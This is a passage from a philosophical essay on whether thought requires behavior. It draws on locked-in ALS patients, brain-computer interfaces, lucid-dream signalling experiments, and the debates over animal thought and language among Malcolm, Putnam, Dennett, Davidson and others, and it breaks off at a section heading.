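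In 2017 Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues claimed in *PLOS Biology* that four completely locked-in people had answered yes-or-no questions with about 70% accuracy through changes in blood oxygen, measured by light sensors on the scalp. Martin Spüler, a computer scientist, reanalyzed the data and found no sign that the method could distinguish "yes" from "no". An inquiry by the German Research Foundation concluded in 2019 that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had committed scientific misconduct. Both men disputed the finding, and the journal retracted the paper that December. The retraction removes a reason for believing that the four patients were thinking, but it does not show that they were not.

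Some of the same researchers then worked with a German man, born in 1985, whose ALS had left him unable to speak or walk by the end of 2015. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes how he gradually lost his means of communication. He used an eye tracker until he could no longer hold his gaze steady. His family then watched for small eye movements that meant "yes", and later a device detected the electrical signals of those movements. This method stopped working in February 2019. In March, surgeons implanted two grids of 64 electrodes each in the parts of his brain that control and plan movement.

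For almost three months, the patient could not use the implant to communicate. The researchers asked him to try to move his eyes as before, or to attempt or imagine movements of his hand, tongue or foot, but found no consistent response. On day 86, they began using a computer to turn the firing rate of a few of his neurons into a tone that rose when they fired faster and fell when they slowed, and asked him to match a high or low target tone. He could shift the tone on his first attempt, and he matched the target on day 98. On day 106, he began to spell by holding the tone high for "yes" or low for "no" as a synthesized voice read out groups of letters and then single letters.

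In the practice blocks before spelling, he matched the target in 4,936 of 5,700 trials (86.6%). He spelled about one letter a minute. He asked for soup, for a beer through his feeding tube and for an album by the band Tool, played loud. He invited his four-year-old son to watch a Disney film with him. On day 295 he suggested that the researchers add a way to save and edit whole phrases.

The results warrant caution for reasons besides the retraction. The researchers tried the speller on 107 days and got intelligible text on 44 of them. Three of the researchers rated the text's intelligibility, and where the man had misspelled a word, his family or the researchers agreed on what he meant. He may also have kept slight eye movement. When the researchers averaged the signals from his eyes over dozens of trials, they found a small difference between "yes" and "no", though it was too unreliable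 for him to use.

None of this makes it likely that the sentences came from noise. An analyst who chooses among many ways of processing a signal might get 70% accuracy on yes-or-no questions from a signal that is almost all noise, but not a request for a particular album. Putnam made the same point about his V-waves. The possible eye movements are a more serious objection to calling the man a thinker with no behavior. If he still had them, he had a tiny behavior that differed between "yes" and "no", and a behaviorist could try to base an account of his thinking on it. But it is hard to see how thinking about barbecues and soup could consist in a movement like that.

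The tone is an output, so by the time the man was spelling he was, in a broad sense, behaving. The period before that is the relevant one for whether thinking requires a capacity for behavior. On day 85 he had failed every test of following commands by imagined movement, and three weeks later he was spelling his wife's name. He may have begun thinking again in between, but more likely the earlier tests had failed to detect his thinking, as the brain tests failed to detect responses in 69 of the patients whom examiners had seen or heard respond.

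### Whether thinking fades when it has no effect

One hypothesis implies that the patient might not have been thinking during the silence before day 86. In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Birbaumer reviewed attempts to teach 35 severely ill patients, most of them with ALS, to control a brain–computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands. Patients at every stage of paralysis short of being completely locked in could learn to do this, and the severity of their paralysis made no clear difference. But none of the seven completely locked-in patients gained even yes-or-no communication.

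Kübler and Birbaumer's explanation comes from the psychology of learning. When pressing a lever no longer brings food, a rat presses it less and less and finally stops, which psychologists call extinction. A completely paralyzed person's intentions also have no results. She intends to turn her head and it does not turn, or she wants someone to scratch her nose and nobody does. If forming intentions depends on their sometimes working, she will eventually stop forming them. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, 2024) connects this idea with a tradition, traced back through William James to Aristotle, on which people come to think of movements by perceiving them. Birbaumer's *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (2024) still proposes a motor theory of thinking to explain why brain-computer interfaces work for some patients and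 not others.

This hypothesis is weaker than any form of logical behaviorism. Under it, a totally paralyzed person can still think, and only one sort of thinking, planning responses and pursuing goals, will fade if it never has an effect. Idle memories and daydreams could continue. If the hypothesis is true, it matters a great deal to the patients, but it is a fact about how human brains keep working, like the fact that muscles waste without use, and has little bearing on what thinking is.

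The failures that prompted this theory have other possible explanations. ALS sometimes damages the frontal and temporal lobes, so a few of the seven patients may have lost the ability to plan because of the disease itself. Completely locked-in patients also often sleep irregularly, and many see too poorly to use a visual display. The devices themselves often fail too, so the seven failures can be explained without assuming that the patients had stopped thinking.

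Silvoni and colleagues say that a single completely locked-in patient who learned to use a brain–computer interface only after losing all movement would disprove the hypothesis. They think the man who spelled with tones comes close. He had used the same arrangement of letters before, but controlling a tone by changing the firing rate of his neurons was new to him. He may have done it by imagining eye movements, however. They conclude that the hypothesis needs reformulating, with more attention to how long patients have been immobile and to the people around them.

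The case is a less severe test than they suggest. They say he had been completely locked in for more than a year when he made suggestions about the speller, on day 295 after the operation. But he last used his eye-movement device successfully in February 2019, less than a year before that, and for much of the time in between he was spelling and getting what he asked for. His intentions had no results for about four months. Defenders of the hypothesis have never specified how long extinction takes, so they can say that four months was too short.

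The young man who answered questions in Monti's scanner is perhaps more telling. Five years after his accident, and unable to communicate without the scanner, he could still keep a code in mind and use it to answer. He wasn't completely paralyzed and may occasionally have made something happen by moving, but for years he must have had very little influence on anything. The patients whose responses to commands Bodien and colleagues detected only in the brain had also generally been injured longer ago than the rest (a median of 10.7 months against 4.3), which we wouldn't expect if thinking faded quickly when people couldn't act on it. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because patients recover over time and those with the worst injuries die.

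*Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes an earlier case that supports the same conclusion. A person with late-stage ALS and no reliable movement learned new pairings of stimuli through a brain–computer interface and grouped the stimuli as healthy people do. But this patient could already operate the device, so the patient's thinking still had effects.

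The comparison with the rat may also be misleading. The rat gains nothing from pressing the lever if no food comes, but getting a sum right or finally remembering a name can be satisfying in itself. A paralyzed woman who multiplies 17 by 19 may therefore find it satisfying even if nobody ever learns her answer. Extinction seems more likely for intentions to move or to summon help, which are useful only if they succeed. If so, a patient might stop trying to communicate, and therefore fail every test that depends on trying, while continuing to think.

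### The requirements that survive

Smith and the patients who responded to commands only with brain activity show that people can think without moving at the time. They also fail the simple conditional test for a disposition to behave, since they would not have responded outwardly if someone had asked them a question. A philosopher who still holds that thinking requires such a disposition has to say that paralysis or injury masked it. The clinical evidence can neither confirm nor rule out that description.

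These cases don't rule out the view that a thinker must once have been able to act, or must belong to a species whose thoughts normally lead to action. Smith had been talking for decades before he let his colleagues paralyze him, the man with the implant walked until 2015, and every patient in Bodien's study was an adult with no earlier neurological disease. The cases also don't rule out the claim that a thinker must have a working system for *planning* movement, even if the plans are never carried out. Imagining tennis activates that system in patients, and the electrodes that let the man spell were in it too. Somebody who believes that thinking is a kind of rehearsal for action could take both results as support. Imagining a walk through the house uses other regions, but that doesn't refute the claim either, because people who do it still have their motor areas.

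People paralyzed since infancy would provide a test of whether thinking requires past behavior. The nearest group studied is children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, an inherited disease that, in the first months of life, destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Without treatment, these children never sit up unaided. Most of the research also covers milder forms. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested 96 children and adolescents with the three main types and found that their average intelligence was normal. Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, searched thirty years of publications and found only nine studies of cognition that met their criteria. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, studied type 1 specifically.

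Some children with the disease have severe cognitive impairment. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe two in *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*, and propose that the impairment can accompany the disease. It could also come from a lack of oxygen when breathing fails, or from having so little chance to explore, and two cases are too few to tell which. If lack of exploration does hold some children back, that would show that movement helps a mind develop, but not that a mind requires the ability to move.

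Even the most severely affected of these children usually cry, look around and move their faces or fingers, so they have behaved. No one appears to have described a person who had never moved but was found to have been thinking. Such a person would be very hard to recognize, because a doctor could not test her by asking her to imagine playing tennis unless she had learned to understand speech without ever having spoken, pointed or turned toward a voice.

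## Thought and experience in dreams

Most people spend part of every night in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when the brainstem keeps nearly all their muscles slack. People who wake from it often report vivid dreams. If dreams contain thoughts, thinking without behavior is very common. For example, someone who dreams of arguing with a colleague and spots a flaw in the colleague's reasoning would be thinking while lying still.

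### Malcolm's argument

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, held that a sleeping person cannot spot a flaw in anything. His book *Dreaming* (1959) examines the view, which he finds in Aristotle, Descartes, Kant, Freud and Russell, that dreaming is mental activity during sleep. Descartes even thought that a geometer's new proof would be just as good if he discovered it while asleep.

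Malcolm begins with a man who says "I am asleep". The words may come out of a sleeper's mouth, but no court would accept them as evidence that he was asleep at the time. If he was really asserting something, he was awake, and what he asserted was false. One could reply that people assert things to an audience but can judge things silently. Malcolm quotes Thomas Aquinas, who thought that a sleeper sometimes judges that what he sees is a dream. Malcolm's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

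1. If a sleeper could judge anything, he could judge that he was asleep.
2. It makes sense to say that he judges this only if somebody could verify that he does.
3. To verify it, somebody would need a sign that he was aware of saying "I am asleep" to himself while he slept.
4. Any such sign would also show that he was not asleep.
5. So it makes no sense to say that a sleeper judges that he is asleep, or that he judges anything else.
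6. The same goes for other mental acts, so a dream report does not describe thoughts that the dreamer had during sleep.

Someone who mutters "I am asleep" in his sleep does not provide the sign that step 3 requires, because people who talk in their sleep are not aware of what they are saying. His testimony the next morning doesn't provide it either. He may claim that he judged during the night that he was asleep, but this counts as evidence only if he already knew how to apply "I am asleep" to himself, which is what needed to be verified.

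Step 2 is the argument from verification again, and it is no easier to defend here than it was for Carnap. Malcolm's version is stricter in one respect, since Carnap and Hempel would have accepted observations of the sleeper's brain. Malcolm points out that people ordinarily apply the word "asleep" based on someone's posture, closed eyes, regular breathing and failure to react to noises, without considering his brain. He holds that a scientist who tests for dreams by physiology has adopted a new concept of dreaming. So he does make thinking depend on what a thinker could show other people.

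Step 4 is plausible if "asleep" means showing no awareness of anything, but then it follows only that a sleeper doesn't *show* his thoughts. Putnam's X-worlders feel pain but never show it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* makes a similar reply, using David Rosenthal's distinction between a conscious creature, which is awake and responds to its surroundings, and a conscious mental state, which occurs when someone is having an experience. Sleep rules out the first, and Malcolm seems to assume that it therefore rules out the second.

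### Dreams as what people tell on waking

Malcolm does not deny that people dream. In his view, a man's sincerely telling a dream when he wakes settles that he dreamed. He doesn't identify the dream with the telling, just as he wouldn't identify a sore foot with the complaints that let other people know about it. But he thinks there is no event in the night that the report could match or fail to match, and no hour at which the dream took place. If a man wakes with nothing to tell, "You have forgotten your dream" means only that he has no dream to tell.

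Ian Dearden's thesis, also called *Dreaming*, collects cases that fit Malcolm's view badly, some of them from the philosopher David Pears. People sometimes wake, fall asleep again and continue the same dream, and it is natural to say that they had the first half before they woke. Someone telling a dream may correct himself, and Malcolm has trouble explaining what makes the second version better than the first. Someone may also be convinced that there was something striking about the paintwork of a car in his dream, though he can't remember what. Dearden grants that these cases don't refute Malcolm, since the ordinary way of thinking about dreams might be confused.

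Malcolm also discusses a young man who murmurs his sweetheart's name in his sleep. He thinks that saying "He is dreaming about her" amounts to saying that if someone woke him, he could tell a dream about her. This turns a remark about a sleeper's mind into one about a behavioral disposition, much as Ryle's critics accused him of doing with beliefs. Suppose that two men murmur the same name, and that one of them has had a drink that will erase his memory of the night. Malcolm's account has the odd consequence that only the other man is dreaming about his sweetheart, even though the drink's only effect so far is that the man who drank it won't be able to report a dream.

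### Putnam on changing the concept

By 1959 researchers had already connected dream reports with rapid eye movements. Malcolm could not accept this as a discovery about when people dream, because he thought that dreams have no time of occurrence. In *Dreaming and "Depth Grammar"* (1962), Putnam replied that learning more about a thing need not change the meaning of the word for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used the example of multiple sclerosis, as he also did against behaviorist accounts of pain. If doctors trace the disease to a virus, they are still talking about the same disease. Likewise, researchers who find a better way to tell whether people have dreamed than by asking them can still be talking about dreams.

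If Putnam is right, evidence gathered during sleep can override what a person reports on waking. Suppose that a pattern of brain activity nearly always precedes a dream report, and that a man shows this pattern for twenty minutes but reports no dream when he wakes. Scientists could reasonably conclude that he dreamed and forgot. On Malcolm's view, this conclusion is neither true nor false, because there is nothing for it to be about.

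The analogy with a virus may be too simple, because dreaming might not have a single underlying nature as a viral disease does. The discoverers of REM sleep presented it as the brain state that accompanies dreaming, but *Dreaming and REM sleep, history and current conceptions* (2018) describes numerous experiments in the following decades that counted against that idea. People also report dreams when they wake from other stages of sleep. An Italian essay on the dispute, *Sogni, "grammatica" e scienza naturale*, accepts Putnam's criticism of Malcolm's verificationism but rejects his use of the theory of natural kinds, on which words like "water" refer to whatever nature scientists find in the samples. Putnam can answer Malcolm without that theory, as long as something besides the dreamer's report can count for or against the dream having happened.

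### Dennett's cassettes

Daniel Dennett agreed that the usual view of dreams is open to question but thought that evidence could decide the matter. His paper *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976) proposes rivals to the usual view, including one that compares dreams to cassettes. On this theory, the brain composes a dream unconsciously and stores it. When the sleeper wakes, the recording enters his memory, and he seems to recall adventures that he never experienced, even while asleep.

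Some dreams seem to anticipate what wakes the sleeper, which is one reason to take the idea seriously. Suppose a woman dreams of a long train journey that ends when a guard blows his whistle, and wakes to find that the whistle is the kettle downstairs. If she experienced the dream in order, the journey came before the sound it led up to. This could be a coincidence, or the kettle may have been whistling faintly for some time. But perhaps her brain put the story together after the sound began, or already had several stories stored and chose one that ended in a whistle.

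Dennett's cassette theory casts more doubt on experience in dreams than on thought. If the man wakes up able to report a real flaw in his colleague's argument, something in his brain found it, and on this theory that may have happened during the night without his experiencing anything. Strawson's case of the logic problem left alone over a holiday is similar. People who count such unconscious work as thinking can accept the theory and still say that the man thought in his sleep. Only someone who ties thinking to experience, as Strawson does, has to deny it.

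The difference between having an experience and merely acquiring a memory of it may also be less sharp than Dennett's theory requires. Budson, a neurologist, has recently applied his "memory theory of consciousness" to dreams. He holds that the brain system for explicit memory, which people can consciously recall, also produces all conscious experience, including perceptions, thoughts and dreams. If so, the activity of this system at night might be the dream experience itself, and it would be harder to say what a recording without the experience would lack.

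### Signals from inside a dream

In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that he is dreaming. Keith Hearne, a British psychologist, realized that such a dreamer could signal with his eyes, because the paralysis of REM sleep spares the eye muscles. Before going to sleep, the dreamer agrees to look left and right a set number of times once he knows he is dreaming. Hearne recorded such signals in 1975, and Stephen LaBerge obtained them independently at Stanford University a few years later.

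A lucid dreamer who sends this signal seems to do what Aquinas described and Malcolm thought impossible. He judges that he is asleep and dreaming, and he tells someone so. Malcolm was right that nobody would accept the dreamer's word as evidence that he is asleep. Researchers establish that from recordings of his brain, eyes and chin muscles, and the signal shows that he *knows* it. So the dreamer can assert "I am asleep" even though his assertion is useless as evidence of sleep.

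Researchers have also used eye signals to mark when events in a dream begin and end, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole dream appears in memory on waking. In an experiment described in *The new science of sleep*, lucid dreamers in a brain scanner signaled when they were about to clench first one hand and then the other in the dream. The researchers then compared their brain activity with the activity seen during actual hand clenching. But each dreamer had a plan from the day before, so a defender of the cassette theory could say that the sleeping brain was carrying it out without any experience.

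This is harder to say when the dreamer doesn't know what the questions will be. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021) combined the work of four laboratories that asked dreamers questions. Some of the 36 participants had hardly ever had a lucid dream, while others had them often. One had narcolepsy, a disorder that brings on REM sleep quickly and, in his case, frequent lucid dreams. While awake, the participants practiced the method of answering, but they did not know which questions they would get.

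A 19-year-old American signaled during a nap that he was dreaming, and an experimenter asked him for 8 minus 6. He answered within three seconds by moving his eyes left and right twice, and gave the same answer when asked again. A German participant received "4 minus 0" as colored flashes in Morse code and replied with four eye movements. A participant with narcolepsy answered yes-or-no questions by contracting the muscles for smiling or frowning.

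Most attempts to question dreamers failed. Participants signaled a lucid dream in 26% of 57 sessions, and experimenters asked them 158 questions during those dreams. They answered 29 correctly (18.4%) and 5 incorrectly. Raters could not agree on the response to another 17.7% of the questions, and about 60% got no response. All 29 correct answers came from six people. Still, random eye movements would not produce nearly six right answers for every wrong one, since the arithmetic problems had at least four possible answers. When two of the laboratories questioned participants in REM sleep who showed no sign of lucidity before or after waking, they got one correct answer in 379 attempts.

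Three sleep specialists who didn't know when the questions had been asked scored the recordings, and they agreed unanimously that 26 of the 29 correct answers came during REM sleep. Konkoly and colleagues allow that parts of a brain might be awake while others are in REM sleep, and the American's description fitted sleep paralysis, in which a person feels awake but can't move, as well as a lucid dream. Malcolm would presumably say that anyone who answers a question is not sound asleep. He can use the phrase that way, but then "Nobody thinks while sound asleep" would be true of any sleeper who showed that he was thinking, however much he had been thinking before the question came.

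Participants' reports after waking sometimes differed from the recordings. The German participant insisted that the problem had been "4 plus 0". Others remembered a different answer from the one they had signaled, or did not remember the exchange at all. In these cases researchers could show that a dream report was wrong about what had happened during sleep. This counts against Malcolm's view that a sincere report settles what someone dreamed, and against taking reports at face value, as most of his opponents had done.

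A dream that the brain recorded in advance, as if on a cassette, cannot contain the answer to a question that an experimenter has not yet asked. Dennett's theory could still be true if the brain unconsciously heard the question, worked out the answer and moved the eyes, then inserted a memory of having done so. But such a sleeper is following instructions and solving problems, and a skeptic could just as easily say that people who answer questions while awake only remember having been conscious. The theory remains more plausible for dreams during which the sleeper and experimenter do not communicate.

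### Whether paralysis masks the dreamer's dispositions

A philosopher who thinks that thought requires a behavioral disposition can treat the paralysis of REM sleep as a mask, which blocks the disposition's expression without removing it. The brainstem inhibits the nerve cells that drive the muscles of the limbs and trunk, so commands to move have little effect there. This paralysis is a better candidate for a mask than most brain injuries because it is temporary and ends without any repair.

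The paralysis of REM sleep sometimes fails. In REM sleep behavior disorder, which mostly affects older people, sleepers shout, punch, kick or throw themselves out of bed. When they wake, they often describe a dream that fits what they did, such as one about fighting off an attacker. It seems that dreamers are generally disposed to act on their dreams and that the paralysis normally keeps them from hurting themselves.

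Malcolm considered sleepers who struggle and cry out in nightmares. Dearden reports that Malcolm could say either that it is doubtful whether they are asleep, or that observers have found only a correlation between movements in the night and stories in the morning, with no third thing connecting them. Both replies have unattractive consequences. The first would make whether a person is asleep depend on whether an inhibitory circuit in the brainstem was working. The second would make it a coincidence that a man who was punching his pillow tells a story about a fight.

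But the disorder does not show that a dreamer has the *ordinary* dispositions of someone who believes what he dreams. A waking man who thinks a bull is chasing him will say "Yes" if a friend asks whether there is a bull, and will look for a gate. A dreamer with the disorder, though not paralyzed, kicks at a bull that isn't there and doesn't respond to the friend. Paralysis is therefore only part of the reason dreamers don't respond as a waking man would. During REM sleep, most sounds also either don't reach the dreamer or reach him altered, as part of the dream.

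If the friend shouts loudly enough to get through, the dreamer usually wakes, and the belief in the bull is gone before he can express it. In that respect sleep resembles a fink more than a mask. Lewis could still attribute the disposition to the sleeper by asking what the sleeper would say if he kept his present brain state while hearing the question. It isn't obvious that anyone can answer this, since hearing and answering a question is so unlike what a brain in that state does.

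Dreams outside REM sleep raise a further difficulty for dispositionalists. The paralysis of REM sleep is absent then, yet most people who report such dreams have been lying quietly. Dispositionalists can suggest that something else in sleep blocks the dreamers' movements. This may be true, but unless they can say what it is, they are assuming that a disposition exists because their theory requires one.

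### From lucid dreams to ordinary ones

Lucid dreamers are unusual, especially when they answer questions. They know where they are sleeping and remember what an experimenter told them beforehand. If these abilities are what enable them to think, the experiments show little about the dreamer who believes he is really in a seminar with his colleague.

They do refute any argument that sleep as such excludes thought, which is what Malcolm claimed. They also make it hard to believe that experience in dreams begins with lucidity. Konkoly and colleagues remark that lucidity is fragile, and that a dreamer can know at one moment that he is dreaming, take the dream for waking life at the next, and perhaps then realize the truth again. It would be strange if he stopped having experiences each time he was taken in. One German participant answered "5 minus 2" correctly by eye signal during REM sleep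 and said afterwards that he had not known he was dreaming. In his dream he was lying in bed in the laboratory, solving problems that came from a beeping lamp. (The real lamp didn't beep.)

An experiment using facial muscles, which go less slack during sleep than limb muscles, produced many more responses from ordinary sleep. Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli reveal transient periods*, played words and invented words to 27 people with narcolepsy and 21 without it as they napped. The participants had to smile three times for one kind and frown three times for the other. Each minute with words alternated with a minute of silence, and the researchers discarded responses made when a sleeper had briefly woken.

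| Group and stage of sleep | Responded when words were playing | Same movements during silence |
|---|---|---|
| With narcolepsy, lucid REM sleep | 52.7% | 6% |
| With narcolepsy, non-lucid REM sleep | 34.2% | 1.4% |
| Without narcolepsy, non-lucid REM sleep | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Without narcolepsy, N2 (light non-REM sleep) | 4.7% | 1.9% |

In non-lucid REM sleep, participants with narcolepsy chose the right muscle about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were no more accurate when lucid. Participants without narcolepsy responded too rarely in REM sleep for a similar calculation, but in N2 they were right about 84% of the time. Sleepers also took about a tenth of a second longer to respond to invented words than to real ones, as people do when awake. Words produced more responses than silence in every case except the deepest sleep of participants without narcolepsy.

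So sleepers don't have to be lucid to understand an instruction well enough to act on it. It is less clear whether they consciously thought about the words. After naps in which participants with narcolepsy had responded, they remembered doing the task in 76% of cases if they had been lucid but in only 15.5% if they had not, and none of the participants without narcolepsy remembered it. The brain might be able to sort words automatically by a rule practiced beforehand, and other studies have found that sleeping brains process the meaning of words to some extent without any sign of awareness. But people forget most of what happens while they sleep, so the lack of a memory is also weak evidence against conscious thought, as it was for patients who squeezed a hand during surgery.

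Brain recordings provide some evidence about dreams without requiring the dreamer to respond. Konkoly and colleagues describe work by Francesca Siclari and others that compared sleep before dream reports with sleep before reports of nothing. Slow-wave activity toward the back of the brain was lower before dream reports, in both REM and non-REM sleep. The location of faster activity corresponded to some of the content, such as whether the dream involved movement or a sense of place. Most of these dreams were probably ordinary. Because the activity occurred during sleep, the brain does not invent the whole dream on waking, but these recordings alone can't rule out Dennett's idea that dreams are composed unconsciously.

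Together, these results make it likely that ordinary dreams are experiences people have while asleep. They show less about how much thinking these dreams contain.

### Whether dreamers reason or only seem to

People sometimes wake from a dream with an idea that seemed brilliant and find that it is nonsense. They may have dreamed the feeling of having proved something without dreaming a proof. Similarly, the man who dreams that he has spotted a flaw might feel triumphant and see an imaginary colleague look embarrassed without dreaming any argument or flaw.

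Real and apparent reasoning are hard to distinguish in a dream report given after waking. A dreamer who wakes and can state a flaw in the dream's reasoning may have found it during the dream or in the first seconds afterwards. Asking questions during the dream avoids this problem. A dreamer who is asked for 8 minus 6 and signals 2 has answered correctly, whatever it felt like. He also has to remember the code and convert the number into eye movements. The German participants had to learn to decode flashes or beeps, then hold the numbers in mind before doing the sum. Some of these steps depend on earlier ones, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

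All the sums were very easy, though, and an adult may remember that 8 minus 6 is 2 without calculating it. Konkoly and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Strauss and Dehaene read equations to sleepers. When people are awake and attentive, their brains react differently to correct and incorrect equations. This difference mostly disappeared in N2 and REM sleep, and Strauss and Dehaene concluded that sleepers no longer compute the result. The two findings are compatible if sleepers do arithmetic only when they take up a problem as a task. In that case, the correct answers would have come from people who were trying to solve the problems.

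People are usually uncritical in ordinary dreams. They talk to the dead or find an extra floor in their house, and rarely infer that they are asleep. Parts of the frontal lobes that help with planning and checking are less active in REM sleep, which may be why. But a dreamer can still reason, even if he reasons badly. Suppose he hears footsteps, thinks that the burglar must have found the key, and hides in the cupboard. If the thought about the key led him to hide, he reasoned from what he took to be the facts. If the hiding merely came after the thought, he only seemed to reason. Both kinds of dream probably occur, and a report of hiding in the cupboard does not show which kind it was.

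The evidence supports the view that some people can do simple, deliberate thinking in REM sleep, and it would be surprising if they did so only when researchers were there to ask. It does not support Kant's suggestion that the mind might reason best in the deepest sleep, which he made because our only ground for denying it is that we remember nothing.

### Whether the signals help the behaviorist

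A behaviorist might welcome these findings, because dreamers, who had seemed to think without behaving, can answer questions by moving their eyes or faces. Perhaps anyone who thinks in a dream has at least a disposition to signal, and Hearne and his successors were the first to give dreamers a chance to act on it.

About 60% of the 158 questions put to lucid dreamers got no response, which counts against the view that thinking requires a capacity for behavior. Some of those dreamers may not have heard the question, and some may have woken or lost track of what they were doing, but all had signaled shortly before that they knew they were dreaming. It is hard to believe that their thinking stopped whenever they failed to answer. A behaviorist can reply that a disposition to answer needn't be reliable, but can't easily explain what that disposition consists in, other than a brain state, when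 the dreamer didn't hear anything.

The timing of the training is a further problem. The American student had never agreed on a code with anyone before he came to the laboratory, and he had reported only two lucid dreams. In those earlier dreams he had no disposition to move his eyes twice for "2" or three times for "I am dreaming". It would be very odd to conclude that he did not then know he was dreaming. The practice session gave him a way to tell people something he could already think.

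A behaviorist could appeal to the *ability* to learn such a code, or to the fact that a dreamer's eyes are free to move. Rapid eye movements are observable, so under a literal reading of the definition a person in REM sleep is behaving. If this satisfies the requirement, it does so only trivially. An observer can't tell from an ordinary dreamer's eye movements whether he is dreaming of arguing with a colleague or running from a bull, and the man's having found the flaw can't consist in such movements.

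The signals do provide evidence of thought in dreams, and the behaviorist is right that researchers depend on behavior for such evidence. They could interpret brain recordings from silent sleepers only because other sleepers woke up and described their dreams, and they could be sure of arithmetic in a dream only because the dreamer moved his eyes to answer. Malcolm mistook this dependence for a fact about what dreams are. Once dreamers could answer, researchers learned that he had been wrong about those who did, and had reason to think he had been wrong about the rest.

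## Thought without language in animals and in people with aphasia

Philosophers have treated speech as essential to thought more often than any other kind of behavior, and several have held that a creature without language has no thoughts at all. A person who lies still through a dream can usually say something about it in the morning, but dogs and apes can never say what they were thinking, and some people lose most of their language after a stroke.

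### Descartes's test

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagines a machine that looks and moves like a human. It could cry out when someone touched it, and even utter words, but Descartes thinks it could never arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He thinks animals can't do this either. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but don't show that they are thinking what they say, whereas people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood. He concludes that animals have no reason at all.

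Descartes took thinking to be the activity of an immaterial soul, which could go on without a body. He treated speech as evidence of thought rather than as thought itself. In a 1649 letter to the philosopher Henry More, he called it the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body. He also admitted that nobody can prove that animals have no thoughts, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. When he took animals' lack of speech as evidence that they don't think, he assumed that any thinker able to make signs would use them to express its thoughts. But a creature might think without being able to put its thoughts into sentences, as seems to be true of some people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage.

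### Davidson's argument that belief requires language

Davidson denied that Swampman has thoughts, and he also denied that dogs do. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) he argues that thinking requires language. He discusses Malcolm's story about a dog that chases a cat toward an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't notice, rears up against the oak and barks. Malcolm remarked that anyone would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

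Davidson argues that to have a belief about a tree, the dog would need many other beliefs, for instance that trees grow, have leaves and can burn. None of these is essential, but without many of them we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree. It is also unclear which belief the dog has. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, a person can still believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree, and she can tell us so. It is hard to see what the dog could do to show that it believed one and not the other.

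Davidson grants that this does not settle the matter, since some behavior other than speech might be complex enough to reveal such a network of beliefs. His main argument is different:

1. A creature has thoughts of any kind only if it has beliefs.
2. It has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. It has the concept of belief only if it has language.
4. So a creature without language has no thoughts.

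Davidson supports step 2 with an example about surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson argues that to be surprised, the man must notice that his belief was false, so he needs the idea of a belief as something that can be true or false.

For step 3, Davidson compares thinking to surveying. A person bolted to the earth could tell the direction of an object but not its distance, because measuring distance takes bearings from two places. Similarly, Davidson thinks a creature gets the idea of an objective world, one it could be mistaken about, by comparing its responses to things with another creature's. He thinks the two must communicate to do this. He admits that he does not know how to show that this is the only way.

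If Davidson's argument worked, it would rule out thought not only in dogs but also in Strawson's Weather Watchers, who have never responded to one another. On his view, the paralyzed woman could still think, because she talked with people for years before her injury. His requirement therefore concerns a thinker's history of interaction with others, not her present ability to speak.

### Replies from Searle, Glock and Bermúdez

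John Searle, in "Animal Minds" (1994), disputes step 2. A dog barking up the wrong tree may see the cat, stop, and run to the right tree. It has corrected its belief about where the cat is. To do this, the dog must be able to tell whether the cat is in a particular tree, but Searle sees no reason why it must also think about its own belief.

This seems a good reply. Perhaps surprise in Davidson's demanding sense does require the concept of belief, but a creature can expect something, find that it was wrong and revise its expectations without being surprised in that sense. Young children raise a similar problem. Most three-year-olds fail the usual tests of whether they understand that someone else has a false belief, yet they plainly believe a great many things. (They also talk, so they count only against step 2.)

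Searle says we are confident that dogs have minds because their eyes, ears and nervous systems resemble ours and connect perception to behavior in similar ways. He does not think behavior alone justifies attributing a mind to a dog, since a car radio produces far more intelligent speech than any dog.

In "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000), Hans-Johann Glock accepts that beliefs come in groups but denies that the groups must be as large as ours. For example, a dog may have learned that it cannot climb the thing in front of it and that cats can. If nothing would distinguish a cat's being "in the oak" from its being "in the oldest tree" for the dog, the dog has neither of those precise beliefs, but it can still have a cruder one. Glock holds that animals can have only the thoughts they could show in their behavior. Wittgenstein had similarly said that a dog can expect its master at the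 door, but that nothing it does could amount to expecting him the day after tomorrow. So Glock doesn't require speech for thought, but he still requires some possible behavior, and the Weather Watchers would also fail that requirement.

José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking without Words* (2003), holds that what an animal believes depends on what would have to be true for its actions to succeed, which resembles Papineau's account of content. But he agrees with Davidson about step 3. Bermúdez argues that one can think about a thought only if it is in a form one can examine, and that only sentences provide this. On his view, a dog can believe that the cat is in the tree but cannot think about what another dog believes.

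### Thinking something and having the thought

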